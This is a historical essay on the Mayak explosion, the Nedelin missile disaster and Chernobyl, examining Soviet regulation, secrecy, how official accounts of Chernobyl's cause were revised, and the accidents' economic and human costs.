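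A reply might not have saved the reactor. The commission saw nothing wrong with the idea of the test and thought that the plan and the operating instructions together were a sufficient basis for running it safely, although the plan's safety measures were weak. The problem was that the people who wrote the plan did not know how an RBMK behaved in those conditions. To know this, an inspector would have needed the 1983 letters about the rods and enough physics to connect them with a turbine test. The regulator did not get its own technical center until 1987.

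The state then punished the regulator's officials for failing to use powers they hardly had. In July 1986 the government removed the regulator's chairman, Yevgeny Kulov, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Fire Head of Atomic Safety Panel*. A year later a court convicted Laushkin and five members of the plant's staff. Time's *Judgment at Chernobyl* says he was charged with failing to carry out his responsibilities. He got two years in a labor camp, while the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer got ten each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp*.

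Laushkin may have been negligent. The reactor ran with too small a margin for hours on the day before the explosion, and an attentive inspector might have objected. Outsiders cannot judge, because the court heard its 51 witnesses in private. But if Russian Life is right, the court jailed one of the few officials who had put the danger in writing. Soviet officials promised at least three more trials, of people at higher levels, but no RBMK designer seems ever to have stood trial.

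### The account of 1986

The first people to explain the explosion had an interest in what the explanation would be. On 5 May 1986 a commission under Alexander Meshkov, first deputy minister of Minsredmash, reported that the cooling water flow had broken down and the resulting steam had caused the runaway. V. P. Volkov, who led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, had already written to his director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the reactor's design and not the operators, and on 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. By the end of the month the pumps' designers had shown that the pumps kept working, and experts from the Ministry of Energy had blamed the rods and the steam effect, along with the crew's violation of the margin.

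An interdepartmental council met twice in June to settle the matter. Aleksandrov, the physicist who measured radiation along the Techa in 1951, chaired it, although his own institute had supervised the RBMK. According to Shteynberg's commission, the council paid too little attention to calculations that pointed to the reactor's design, and blamed only staff errors.

On 3 July the Politburo heard a more balanced account from Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation. He blamed both crude violations by the staff and "serious flaws in the design of the reactor", but called the staff's mistakes the key cause, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1986). Other notes of the session, also published by the National Security Archive, record Mikhail Gorbachev telling the scientists and ministers that they had promised safety for thirty years while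 their ministries and institutes were "outside control". In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), Gorbachev recalls that "they gagged" Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, after a 1979 debate about building nuclear plants in densely populated areas.

*‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, a newspaper report archived by Papers Past, names the four officials the Politburo dismissed. Three were Kulov, Meshkov and a deputy director of the design institute. The fourth was G. A. Shasharin, a deputy minister of energy who had helped write the report blaming the rods. The leadership therefore held the designers partly responsible, but in the same decision it dismissed one of the officials who had said they were.

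Foreigners heard much less about the design. In August, at an IAEA meeting in Vienna, a Soviet delegation under Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute attributed the accident to "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the crew. INSAG-1, the advisory group's first report, largely accepted this explanation. The group found it plausible and did not look for another. It had no copies of the operating rules to check the accusations against, and it based some of what it published on remarks that Soviet experts made during the following week.

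Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute, which prepared the Vienna report, had by then examined 13 possible causes and found that only the rods fitted the evidence. He does not know why the delegation told the outside world something else, but he assumes that Minsredmash persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

### How the regulator's inquiry changed the verdict

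Foreign specialists were the first to find flaws in the Soviet account. When American experts put the Soviet figures into their own model, it did not produce an explosion, and Western analysts suggested that the control rods had added the reactivity needed to cause one. Soviet experts admitted the rod effect at a conference in 1987 but kept to the official explanation.

In 1989 Shteynberg took the matter to Vadim Malyshev, the regulator's chairman. He pointed out that engineers were rebuilding the control rods and cores of every RBMK, which made little sense if the crew had caused the accident. Malyshev agreed to an inquiry but warned that it could have serious political consequences, so its evidence had to be beyond reproach. The regulator was stronger by then. It had hired engineers who had worked on the clean-up, and in June 1989 the government had merged it with the general industrial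 inspectorate.

Shteynberg checked each accusation from 1986 against the rules in force when the institutes designed the reactor and when it exploded. The designers' institutes had refused to give him the reactor's data, but specialists at Minsredmash institutes did some of the calculations at his request.

Several accusations against the crew proved wrong. INSAG-1 had stated that the rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed before the accident. No document forbade running all eight main pumps together either, though some of them pumped more water than the rules allowed. The crew had blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when its turbines stopped. INSAG-1 had concluded that this signal would have saved the reactor, but the procedures required the crew to block it at low power, and a shutdown at that moment might have destroyed the reactor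 earlier. The crew had also disconnected the emergency cooling system, with the chief engineer's permission. Shteynberg's commission still counted that as a violation, but agreed with the IAEA group that it did not affect the accident.

The designers' institutes had their own working group, and Shteynberg says that by 1991 its conclusions did not differ in principle from his. The advisory group printed both reports in INSAG-7 and shifted the emphasis from the crew to the design and the lack of effective regulation. It added that its first account would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the rod design in 1986.

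This inquiry is the best thing on the regulator's record, but it came five years too late. It compared the reactor's design with the regulations, which required no secret knowledge of the accident. Much of that work could have been done in 1984 from the safety report and the two letters about the rods.

### What the operators did wrong

In INSAG-7, the IAEA group upholds most of INSAG-1 and calls critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". Its harshest criticism is that when the crew could not get back to 700 megawatts, they changed the plan and went ahead at 200 without stopping to work out the consequences. The group thinks they should have halted the test and had somebody evaluate the change.

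The operators also broke the rule on the reactivity margin. They were required to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods, but on the morning of 25 April they ran it below that level for hours. Shteynberg's commission assumed that this was deliberate. In the last hour they raised so many rods that, in the IAEA group's view, the emergency system would have been compromised even with well-designed rods. The group also criticized the plant for taking its protective systems too lightly. The emergency cooling stayed disconnected for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, because the grid controller in Kyiv had asked for a delay.

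The procedures described the operating reactivity margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread and did not mention that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control desk and took minutes to produce a figure, so the crew very likely did not know the margin during the test. Breaking the rule on the margin was careless, but the crew did not knowingly compromise the emergency shutdown.

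The reactor could also reach the dangerous state without any violation. Shteynberg's commission described a reactor at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods. If an automatic system cut its power to between 200 and 300 megawatts, which the procedures allowed, the margin could fall below 15 within about an hour. Any attempt to shut the reactor down after that might have repeated the accident. The explosion happened that night because of the crew's decisions. A more cautious crew would have avoided it, but crews at every RBMK in the country would have had to keep avoiding it.

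It is still unclear why the operator pressed the button. The commission could not establish the reason in 1991. Shteynberg has since said that the test was over and the shift supervisor had ordered a normal shutdown. In both accounts, the instruments had shown nothing that called for an emergency stop.

### Did economics beat safety?

The design documents give good support to Shteynberg's explanation that economics always won when it conflicted with safety. In describing the control system, the designers called the usual practice of dropping all the rods in an emergency unacceptable for plants that supplied a large share of a region's electricity. When an automatic switch between two safety settings threatened to shut reactors down unnecessarily, they had operators do the switching instead. Plant staff also worked under bonuses and penalties that encouraged output.

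But money does not explain everything. The commission thought that the designers knew of the faults but never worked out how bad the consequences could be. Soviet computers were poor, and models good enough to simulate an RBMK in three dimensions appeared only shortly before the accident. Volkov mainly blamed the scientific managers' failure to understand the steam effect. The designers were probably weighing a vague worry, rather than a catastrophe they foresaw, against the definite cost of more expensive electricity. An independent regulator's job would have been to make them find out how serious the danger was.

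Chernobyl, unlike Mayak, had written rules that covered the danger. Additional rules, such as a minimum power level or required approval for tests, would have helped only a little. Enforcing the existing rules would have kept the reactor from starting.

In 1975 the only inspectors of reactor physics belonged to Minsredmash, so nobody outside the program could stop the work. After 1983 a committee outside the ministry, Gosatomenergonadzor, was responsible for oversight, but there is no sign that it could have closed a reactor against the government's wishes. Its failure therefore supports the symptom view less than it first appears to. If the committee had held that power and been afraid to use it, that would be evidence that the political system was the real obstacle. Because it never had the power, its failure mostly shows that a regulator needs more than a founding decree. Defenders of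 the symptom view can fairly reply that the same political system decided how much power to give the committee.

Two institutes had described the rod fault in letters by February 1984, and the regulator's own inspectors may have had doubts about the whole reactor type. But no one had both the expertise to see what the letters meant and the authority to demand an answer to them.

The historian Sonja Schmid (2011) argues that Chernobyl "was not a disaster waiting to happen", because it occurred despite continuing efforts to improve the design, the training and communication between organizations. Volkov concluded that such an accident was bound to happen. Schmid is right about the efforts. The ministry changed the fuel in 1976, the institutes proposed better rods in 1977 and 1983, and in December 1984 an interdepartmental council approved measures to bring the older RBMKs partly into line with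 the regulations, although its experts overlooked some of the most important faults. But all of these efforts came from the organizations that had designed or ran the reactors, and they could let their own proposals lapse without having to explain why to anyone.

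## What was kept secret, and what difference it made

The staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really gone wrong near Leningrad in 1975. That was probably the most damaging secret in this history, because it kept the people running a dangerous reactor from finding out about its faults. The Soviet state also hid its accidents from the public and from foreign governments. That secrecy could leave a family drinking contaminated milk or cause American engineers to miss a warning, but Soviet engineers could still correct the fault if somebody told them about it. Secrecy can be blamed for the accidents themselves only where there is evidence that it kept engineers from learning something they needed.

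### What people near Mayak heard

On the day the tank exploded, people in the southern Urals saw unusual bluish-violet colors in the sky. The regional press suggested they were polar lights, according to Thomas Rabl's 2012 article for the Environment & Society Portal. Within days officials were ordering farmers to slaughter their animals, bury their crops and plow up their fields, without saying why. Workers at the plant were not free to explain, because everyone employed in the closed city had signed an oath of secrecy, the historian Kate Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion*.

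Rabl thinks everybody could work out that there had been a major accident at Mayak. That is likely, since the plant had already poisoned the Techa River, but farmers still could not have worked out from this which meadows were safe. In early 1958 officials closed about 700 square kilometers and put police around it. People kept using part of this land because they had too little clean pasture and nobody had officially told them it was contaminated.

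In *Kyshtym*, Stefan Füglister, a campaigner who has met many of the victims, repeats worse stories from eyewitnesses. They say that whole school classes cleared an evacuated village without masks or protective clothing, and that a hospital kept the victims of the blast in a separate wing where nobody could speak to them. Füglister says the patients never learned their diagnosis. He gives few ways to check these memories. Doctors found no acute radiation sickness among the villagers, so if the hospital story is true, the patients were more likely soldiers or workers from the site.

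News of the explosion still spread. The CIA first heard of it in May 1958, when Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels World's Fair independently told much the same story of an accidental atomic explosion, according to *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a 1977 NZPA news agency report. Other CIA reports appear in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a bundle of papers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one, an informant in 1959 described the city of Kamensk-Uralsky, where shops selling milk and meat had closed as a precaution and new supplies arrived two days later by train and truck. A few leading citizens angered the others by wearing small radiation counters.

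A second informant said that employees of a building research institute in the Urals discussed the explosion openly, but he could not tell whether it had been nuclear or chemical. An engineer responsible for another waste tank would have needed to know that the cooling had been off and the salts had dried out, and rumors did not include that kind of detail.

### Medvedev and the experts who doubted him

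Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in England, mentioned the disaster in November 1976 in a New Scientist article about Soviet dissidents. He wrote that buried nuclear waste had overheated and erupted like a volcano, that the wind had carried the fallout far, and that hundreds of people had died. Soviet officials denied his account. He was wrong about the burial, and no records support hundreds of deaths from radiation sickness, but he was right about the essentials.

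Medvedev then found his evidence in the open Soviet literature. Ecologists had published studies of plants, fish and deer on contaminated land without saying where the land was or what had contaminated it. Researchers at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, repeated his search through at least 115 articles. Stanley Auerbach explained their reasoning in a briefing transcribed in NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). The strontium levels were too high for a deliberate experiment, and the 21 deer in one study would have needed a large range. The contaminated lakes covered up to about 20 square kilometers.

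The ratio of strontium-90 to cesium-137 in the Soviet studies misled the group. Reactor waste normally contains similar amounts of each, but the studies showed over a hundred times more strontium. Auerbach took this as evidence against Medvedev's account that stored waste had erupted, but Mayak had extracted the cesium before storing the waste. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980), in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, still concluded that the contaminated zone was apparently real.

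Other American specialists were more skeptical. In *Science* in 1979, W. Stratton and colleagues called a steam explosion in a waste tank "most improbable", because engineers can predict the heat and could make the cooling highly reliable. They proposed fallout from a weapons test instead. *Soviet nuclear disasters*, an essay on the case, says they assumed that Soviet managers would apply what Soviet engineers knew.

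The Energy Department then commissioned a study from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, Soran and Stillman (1982) accepted that an area east of Kyshtym was contaminated but rejected the claim that an explosion had caused it. They inferred how Mayak worked from Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State. They correctly blamed careless discharges into the Techa for some of the damage, and attributed the rest to acid rain from the plant's chimney.

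They also had to explain away the account of Lev Tumerman, a scientist who drove through the area in 1960 and saw only chimneys where houses had been destroyed. A road sign told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometers. In 1982, an editor's note to *Russian Kyshtym incident*, an article in the journal Nuclear Safety, listed five rival explanations, and the debate continued after that.

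### What the CIA withheld

In 1977 a citizens' group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain 14 CIA documents on the accident. The agency withheld 15 more, mainly on national security grounds. Rabl argues that the CIA clearly understood what had happened by 1960 but kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry, which helped Moscow keep the accident secret.

The agency's papers support only part of this. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (CIA, 1978) is a memorandum to the director in which the acting head of scientific intelligence advised against releasing even an unclassified account. He warned that the agency could get drawn into the American debate over nuclear power and waste storage. But he also called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". Although the CIA had known for twenty years that something terrible had happened near Kyshtym, its specialists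 were still wrong about the cause.

This mattered at Hanford, which in the 1950s had added ferrocyanide to some waste tanks that also contained nitrate. The mixture can explode if it gets hot enough. Yet in January 1978 the Energy Department told a congressman that it had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which radioactive waste exploded. A government laboratory warned of the danger in 1984, but its study did not become public until 1989, according to *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (1990), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress. The danger was probably small. The hottest reading in these tanks was 57 °C, and the lowest temperature at which anyone had seen the reaction start was 230 °C. GAO still thought too little was known about the tanks to rule out an explosion.

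The Soviet Union admitted the 1957 explosion in June 1989, in a brief Tass report about a local dispute over building a nuclear power plant near Chelyabinsk, according to Deseret News' *USSR Admits '57 N-Blast at Weapons Plant*. Tass said the accident had been kept quiet because it happened at a military plant, the Los Angeles Times reported. Soviet specialists later prepared a technical account for the IAEA. Füglister complains that officials first gave the release as 2 million curies and then raised it tenfold, but the first figure probably covered only what left the site.

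Critics in the United States used the new information at once. In December 1989 the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews* (1989) attacked the Energy Department's claim that an explosion at its Savannah River plant would put only one in every million gallons of waste into the air. At Mayak about a tenth of the radioactivity had left the site. Soviet secrecy had kept that lesson from the Americans for three decades, which put the United States at a disadvantage in the contest between the two countries.

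### The plane crash that never happened

Soviet newspapers announced on 26 October 1960 that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. Time called the announcement "curiously noncommittal". That December an Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion and named three of the dead, according to The Space Review. An American CORONA reconnaissance satellite photographed disturbed ground around the R-16's pad at Baikonur a few weeks after the accident. An intelligence officer told Oberg two decades later that "the scorched area was tremendous", but at the time the Americans said as little as the Soviets. By October 1965 the CIA had connected the explosion with the R-16.

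People without access to the photographs made large errors about the accident. A 1965 newspaper headline, *Soviet Secret Weapon Killed 300 in '60 Blast*, gave about three times the likely death toll. Oberg argued in a 1981 book that the rocket that exploded was bound for Mars. He doubted this by 1988, and in April 1989 the article in Ogonyok identified the rocket as an intercontinental missile. The article's author, Aleksandr Bolotin, was a young officer at the cosmodrome. According to the Los Angeles Times, Ogonyok blamed the accident on the race to catch up with the Americans.

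The rocket workers had known about the accident all along. When Oberg visited Baikonur in 1990, its museum displayed a scorched notebook found on an engineer's body. The case had no label because local people did not need one. But the museum's staff had regularly received orders to destroy records. These orders could have done more harm than the invented plane crash, because survivors can describe how terrible an accident was, but few can explain the wiring fault that caused it.

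Secrecy might help explain why so many people were near the rocket at Plesetsk in 1980, if crews there had never heard how the men at Baikonur died. There is no direct evidence on what they knew.

### Could the truth about Bondarenko have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?

Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old member of the first cosmonaut group, died on 23 March 1961, less than three weeks before Gagarin's flight. He was near the end of a long isolation test in a pressure chamber in Moscow, breathing thin air enriched with oxygen. By the usual account, he cleaned his skin with alcohol after removing medical sensors and threw the cotton wool onto a hot plate. His clothes caught fire, and the staff could not open the door until they equalized the pressure. The public learned of his death in April 1986, when the journalist Yaroslav Golovanov wrote about it in Izvestia.

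Some writers on spaceflight think earlier disclosure could have saved the three American astronauts who died in January 1967, when fire broke out in Apollo 1's oxygen-filled cabin during a ground test. The two accidents were alike in that pressure inside kept the door shut during the fire. The timing also supports the claim, because NASA did not settle on pure oxygen for Apollo until 1962.

But NASA already had warnings of its own. In the autumn of 1962, fires injured people in two American test chambers filled with pure oxygen. NASA published a long review of fire hazards in spacecraft cabins in 1964. A fire in an oxygen-enriched Navy diving chamber killed two men in 1965. In 1966, an executive at General Electric wrote to warn the manager of the Apollo spacecraft program about fire.

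Years of flying on pure oxygen without a fire had reassured NASA's managers, who worried mainly about fire in flight, when the cabin pressure would be about a third of what it was on the pad. The pressure in Bondarenko's chamber was also low, so his death would not have drawn attention to the ground test. Disclosing it seems unlikely to have changed the decision in 1962, because injuries to Americans a few months later did not reverse it, although a young man's death can move people whom a technical review does not.

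Soviet engineers lost nothing because of this secret, since the program's leaders knew how Bondarenko had died and their Vostok spacecraft used ordinary air anyway.

### Chernobyl's first three days

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986, and the plant's staff first told Moscow it was intact. Three kilometers away, the 49,000 people of Pripyat spent a normal Saturday, with children at school and playing outdoors. Officials began moving them out at two o'clock on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion, and told them to pack for a few days. Secrecy explains only part of the delay, because doses in the town on Saturday were still below the level at which Soviet rules required an evacuation.

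On Monday morning a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometers away. The Swedes first suspected a leak of their own, but after finding the same contamination elsewhere and checking the winds, they concluded that it came from the Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television news announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that the government had set up a commission. The announcement included no advice about food or milk. Meanwhile, an American news agency reported 2,000 dead, when two people had died so far.

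Not warning people about contaminated milk probably did the most harm. Cows that eat contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk, and it collects in children's thyroid glands. Half of it decays every eight days, so avoiding fresh milk for a few weeks prevents most of the dose. Poland detected the cloud itself and within days was giving protective iodine to millions of children. According to *CIA Chernobyl Files*, an introduction to a set of declassified documents, a 2011 United Nations report put the number of thyroid cancers at 7,000, 15 of them fatal. Some would have occurred without the accident, but contaminated milk probably caused many of the others.

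Britain had handled a similar danger better in October 1957, when a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale less than two weeks after the explosion at Mayak. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full report of the inquiry because he feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the public did not see it until 1988. But within days of the fire, the authorities had banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometers around the plant.

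### Could a regulator have worked in secret?

Secrecy is a poor explanation of how the Mayak and Baikonur accidents began, because the people in charge knew that Mayak's instruments were unreliable and that the missile at Baikonur was leaking. Chernobyl is the best case for the symptom view, because its operators lacked information that others in the Soviet Union had.

A regulator could have told all the other plants what caused an accident at one of them, which is ordinary work for an inspectorate and doesn't require telling the public. The regulator would have needed a legal right to see Minsredmash's files, which the government could have given to inspectors sworn to secrecy.

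Outsiders can inspect weapons plants without publishing their secrets. Health ministry doctors worked in Mayak's closed city. In 1988 the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine the American weapons complex. Its members visited Hanford in December 1989 and sent three experts in March 1990. A week later, the board's *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy* (1990) called for continuous monitoring of the old tanks, with alarms and a plan for responding to them. The board can only make recommendations, so it is not a full independent regulator, but its access shows that military secrecy does not prevent outside inspection.

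Preventing an accident also prevents the harm from hiding it. But once the Chernobyl reactor had exploded, no reactor inspector could have broadcast a warning about contaminated milk. That required a government willing to tell people they were in danger, or a press able to do so without permission.

Secrecy would have hurt a Soviet regulator most in a dispute with a ministry. American law requires the safety board to make its recommendations public, so Congress and the newspapers can see when an energy secretary ignores one. If a minister overruled a Soviet inspector, the inspector could appeal only to the minister's superiors, who had set the minister's production targets.

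## What the accidents cost the Soviet Union

Soviet officials would have had reason to listen to an inspector's appeal only if accidents harmed something they cared about. The accidents killed people, made them ill or drove them from their homes. They also destroyed equipment, made land unusable and lost the state money. They may also have set the country back in its competition with the United States, and only this last harm bears directly on the race argument. Some of these harms could occur without the others, as happened after 1957.

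### Plutonium output after the Mayak explosion

The Soviet Union never declared how much plutonium it made for weapons. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, estimated the yearly output of all three production sites using information about each reactor's power from documents and memoirs.

| Year | Mayak (kg) | Tomsk-7 (kg) | Krasnoyarsk-26 (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
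| 1956 | 469 | 170 | 0 | 639 |
| 1957 | 576 | 170 | 0 | 746 |
| 1958 | 557 | 199 | 101 | 857 |
| 1959 | 557 | 325 | 378 | 1,260 |
| 1960 | 557 | 325 | 378 | 1,260 |
| 1961 | 638 | 527 | 508 | 1,673 |

Mayak's output fell by 3 percent in 1958 and stayed at that level for three years. The explosion probably did not cause this drop. In Diakov's figures, the plant's three largest reactors each lost half a year's output, one in 1958, one in 1959 and one in 1960, which looks like a schedule of overhauls. Meanwhile, two newer sites in Siberia were growing fast, and national output rose by more than two thirds between 1957 and 1959.

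These estimates measure only what the reactors made, so they would not show a month-long stoppage at the chemical plant that extracted plutonium from the reactors' uranium. The explosion hit that plant's waste store. Василенко and colleagues, several of whom work at Mayak, write that the accident made production much harder but did not stop it. Batorshin and Mokrov (2013), in *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident*, a presentation by Mayak itself, list routine production among the plant's first priorities after the explosion. Both accounts come from people with a reason to praise the plant, but nothing in the record contradicts them.

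The accident may have delayed a new chemical plant, which stood unfinished in the path of the cloud. The next day, radiation at some spots on its grounds measured 70 roentgens an hour. Managers halted construction on contaminated ground and put the plant's staff to work on the clean-up. The plant opened in 1959, and it is unclear how much sooner it would have opened without the accident.

In 1957 Mayak made about 11 kilograms of plutonium a week. Diakov assumes that an average Soviet test device contained 4 kilograms, so each week of lost output would have meant almost three fewer bombs. If preventing the explosion had required a six-month halt, the Soviet Union would have lost enough plutonium for about 70. Soviet leaders would have minded that in 1957, when the United States had several times as many warheads as they did.

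But Mayak probably could have prevented the explosion without halting plutonium production. Afterwards, the plant drilled through the clean soil it had spread around the tanks and lowered in water pipes and temperature sensors. According to Batorshin and Mokrov, this restored cooling and monitoring within two to three months. Mayak did this on heavily contaminated ground while still making plutonium. Before the explosion, radiation in the trench had kept repair crews away from the broken instruments, but the plant could have avoided that problem by drilling from above.

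Even a six-month halt would hardly have mattered in the long run. Diakov estimates that Soviet and Russian reactors made 145 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 8. In 2010 Russia still had about 88 tons available for weapons, while the warheads it was keeping needed roughly 25 tons.

Haste also directly reduced output. Mayak's first reactor, its only one at the time, started up in June 1948. By January 1949 it was leaking so often that the plant shut it down for almost three months to replace the lining of every channel. Diakov counts about 150 later occasions on which fuel or channel linings overheated or melted in the production reactors, some of which stopped a reactor for days or weeks. Brown, a historian of the closed city, says Mayak's leaders saved money on training, worker safety and radiation monitoring while they rushed to end the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union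 did end the monopoly in 1949, but the repair used up some of the time the rush appeared to save.

### Land, villages and labor

According to Cochran and colleagues, officials took 106,000 hectares in two provinces out of farming in 1958. That was about one in every 1,800 hectares the Soviet Union sowed. All 47,000 hectares withdrawn in Sverdlovsk province were back in use by 1961, but Chelyabinsk province, nearer the plant, recovered more slowly. Special plows buried the top 10 to 20 centimeters of soil as much as a meter down, and by 1982 farmers were using 82 percent of the withdrawn land again.

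Batorshin and Mokrov say that the authorities resettled 12,763 people, about 2,000 more than the total usually given, destroyed their belongings and repaid their losses in full from the state budget. They do not mention what the villagers thought of the payments. Brown writes that building new villages was expensive, so instead of moving more people off contaminated land, officials sent monitors to buy and destroy any produce that was too radioactive.

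On any plausible estimate, the explosion was a small expense for the Soviet state. Nobody seems to have published a total cost in rubles, but we can work out a rough upper limit for labor. If all 38,500 people in the clean-up had worked on it for a full year at the average Soviet wage, their labor would have cost around 360 million rubles, well under a tenth of a percent of the 1958 state budget. The real labor cost must have been lower, because many were conscripts who worked for a few months.

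Spending on the victims remained small long afterwards. Bellona (2004), an environmental group based in Norway, reported that Russia's budget for victims of the accident that year included $358,800 for construction in the affected districts and $8,700 for social and psychological rehabilitation. Mayak promised another $414,000 for housing from its earnings on reprocessing spent fuel. According to Brown, villagers whom the state never resettled have been suing for damages since the early 2000s, with little success.

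### The R-16's lost months

The accident at Baikonur delayed the missile program. The missile exploded on 24 October 1960, and the next one flew 101 days later, on 2 February 1961, which gives a fairly good estimate of the delay. The Space Review attributes the delay to the deaths of so many people who worked on the program and calls the explosion a major setback. It reports that the missile entered service on 1 November 1961 and that 202 were deployed by 1965.

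Boris Chertok said the first launch was originally planned for July 1961. If he was right, the setback was smaller than it looks, because the R-16 flew five months ahead of its first schedule despite the disaster. The July date comes only from his memoirs, as cited by Smithsonian magazine, but it deserves some trust because he worked for a rival bureau and had no obvious motive to credit Yangel's with being ahead of schedule.

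The Nedelin disaster is probably weaker evidence for the endurance view than it seems. Nedelin rushed the program, lost a missile, a pad and at least 90 people, and still got his weapon sooner than planned. But a careful program could have started testing the same autumn, because the missile had reached Baikonur by September whatever Nedelin did later. If the State Commission had stood down on 23 October, it would have lost the first missile and had to wait for the second. After the explosion it also had to wait for the second, with a wrecked pad and without many of its best engineers. A stand-down might have allowed a launch in December or January, or the search for faults might have taken until February. It is unlikely to have caused a much longer delay than the disaster did.

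Whether or not the missile launched on 2 February reached its target, the armed forces had the R-16 on duty nine months later. If the October launch had succeeded and the remaining tests had taken just as long, the missile would have entered service around the end of July. The accident therefore probably delayed deployment by three months at most. The delay may have been shorter, because a missile with so many faults might well have failed in flight in October.

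Some people connect this delay with the Cuban missile crisis. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba, partly because he had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. If the explosion had caused that shortage, it would have contributed to the crisis.

Khrushchev would probably have had the same reasons to want missiles in Cuba if the October 1960 launch had gone perfectly. Between November 1961 and the middle of 1965 the Soviet Union deployed an average of almost five R-16s a month, so the 101-day delay meant about 15 fewer missiles. By October 1962 the United States had around 300 long-range missiles on land and in submarines, and the Soviet Union had a few dozen, so 15 more would not have closed the gap. The R-16 also had weaknesses that an earlier start would not have fixed. Crews kept the first ones in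 hangars and had to roll them out, raise them and fuel them in the open before launch. The silos that followed from 1963 stood so close together, to share fueling equipment, that one American missile could have destroyed several.

### How many people Chernobyl killed

Two workers died at Chernobyl on the night of the explosion. Doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 others, and 28 of them died within months. The Soviet government's official toll was 31. Almost nobody disputes those deaths, but there is disagreement about how many cancers the accident caused, because doctors cannot trace most cancers to a cause.

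In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated that up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from radiation exposure. The World Health Organization then added about 5,000 deaths among several million people in less contaminated districts. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, who included the rest of Europe, estimated about 16,000 deaths by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace estimated 93,000.

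Much of the difference comes from who is counted. The dose averaged about half a millisievert across Europe's 570 million people, less than a person gets from natural sources in a few months. These doses add up to about 285,000 person-sieverts. Radiation-protection bodies assume roughly one fatal cancer for every 20 person-sieverts, which gives about 14,000 deaths. This calculation assumes that risk is exactly proportional to dose, however small the dose. The assumption is reasonable for setting safety limits, but nobody can check it at half a millisievert, because the extra deaths would be too few to detect among tens of millions of ordinary cancer deaths. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation refuses to publish such projections for this reason.

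The highest figure, 985,000 deaths by 2004, comes from a book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues. They compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributed the difference to radiation. Radiation cannot have caused anything like that many deaths. Death rates rose steeply across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, even in places that received almost no fallout, and the regions they compared differed in many ways besides contamination.

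The most believable death toll from Chernobyl is in the thousands, perhaps above 10,000. Many more people suffered in ways a death toll doesn't include. The authorities moved about 116,000 people in 1986 and more than 200,000 later, and the Chernobyl Forum called the damage to mental health the accident's largest public health problem.

### What Chernobyl cost the state

Soviet officials put direct spending and losses from Chernobyl at about 9.2 billion rubles for 1986 to 1989. Gorbachev later gave a figure of 18 billion. The state budget over those four years was roughly 1,800 billion rubles, so the accident took between half a percent and one percent of it. That is a lot for one accident, but it would not have bankrupted the country. Both figures probably leave out much of the real cost, since the state paid reservists little and valued the land they were cleaning at almost nothing.

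The Soviet Union also lost little electricity at first. Chernobyl's first two reactors restarted in the autumn of 1986, and the third in December 1987. In the year after the explosion, the plant's four reactors produced about 20 billion kilowatt-hours less than they normally would have, a little over one percent of Soviet electricity. The government kept the other RBMKs running because it could not easily replace them, and Russia still runs several.

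Canceled reactors were a larger loss. Builders abandoned Chernobyl's fifth and sixth reactors, a plant near Minsk and a nearly finished one in Crimea, and the Ukrainian parliament banned new reactors in 1990. The accident cut short the government's plan to free oil and gas for export by using nuclear power instead. No rival gained an advantage, however, because American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s.

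Cochran and colleagues report that the Soviet Union began building three fast reactors beside Mayak in 1984. One purpose was to use radioactive water from the plant's reservoirs for cooling, so that more of it would evaporate and the dams on the Techa would be less likely to overflow. Public protests after Chernobyl halted construction in 1987. People whom Mayak had contaminated for decades were finally able to object, but the project they stopped was partly meant to make the old contamination safer.

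Weapons production did not suffer. Diakov's estimates for the three plutonium sites total 4.3 tons in 1985, 4.2 in 1986 and 4.4 in 1987. The Soviet warhead stockpile peaked in 1986, but not because the country was short of plutonium.

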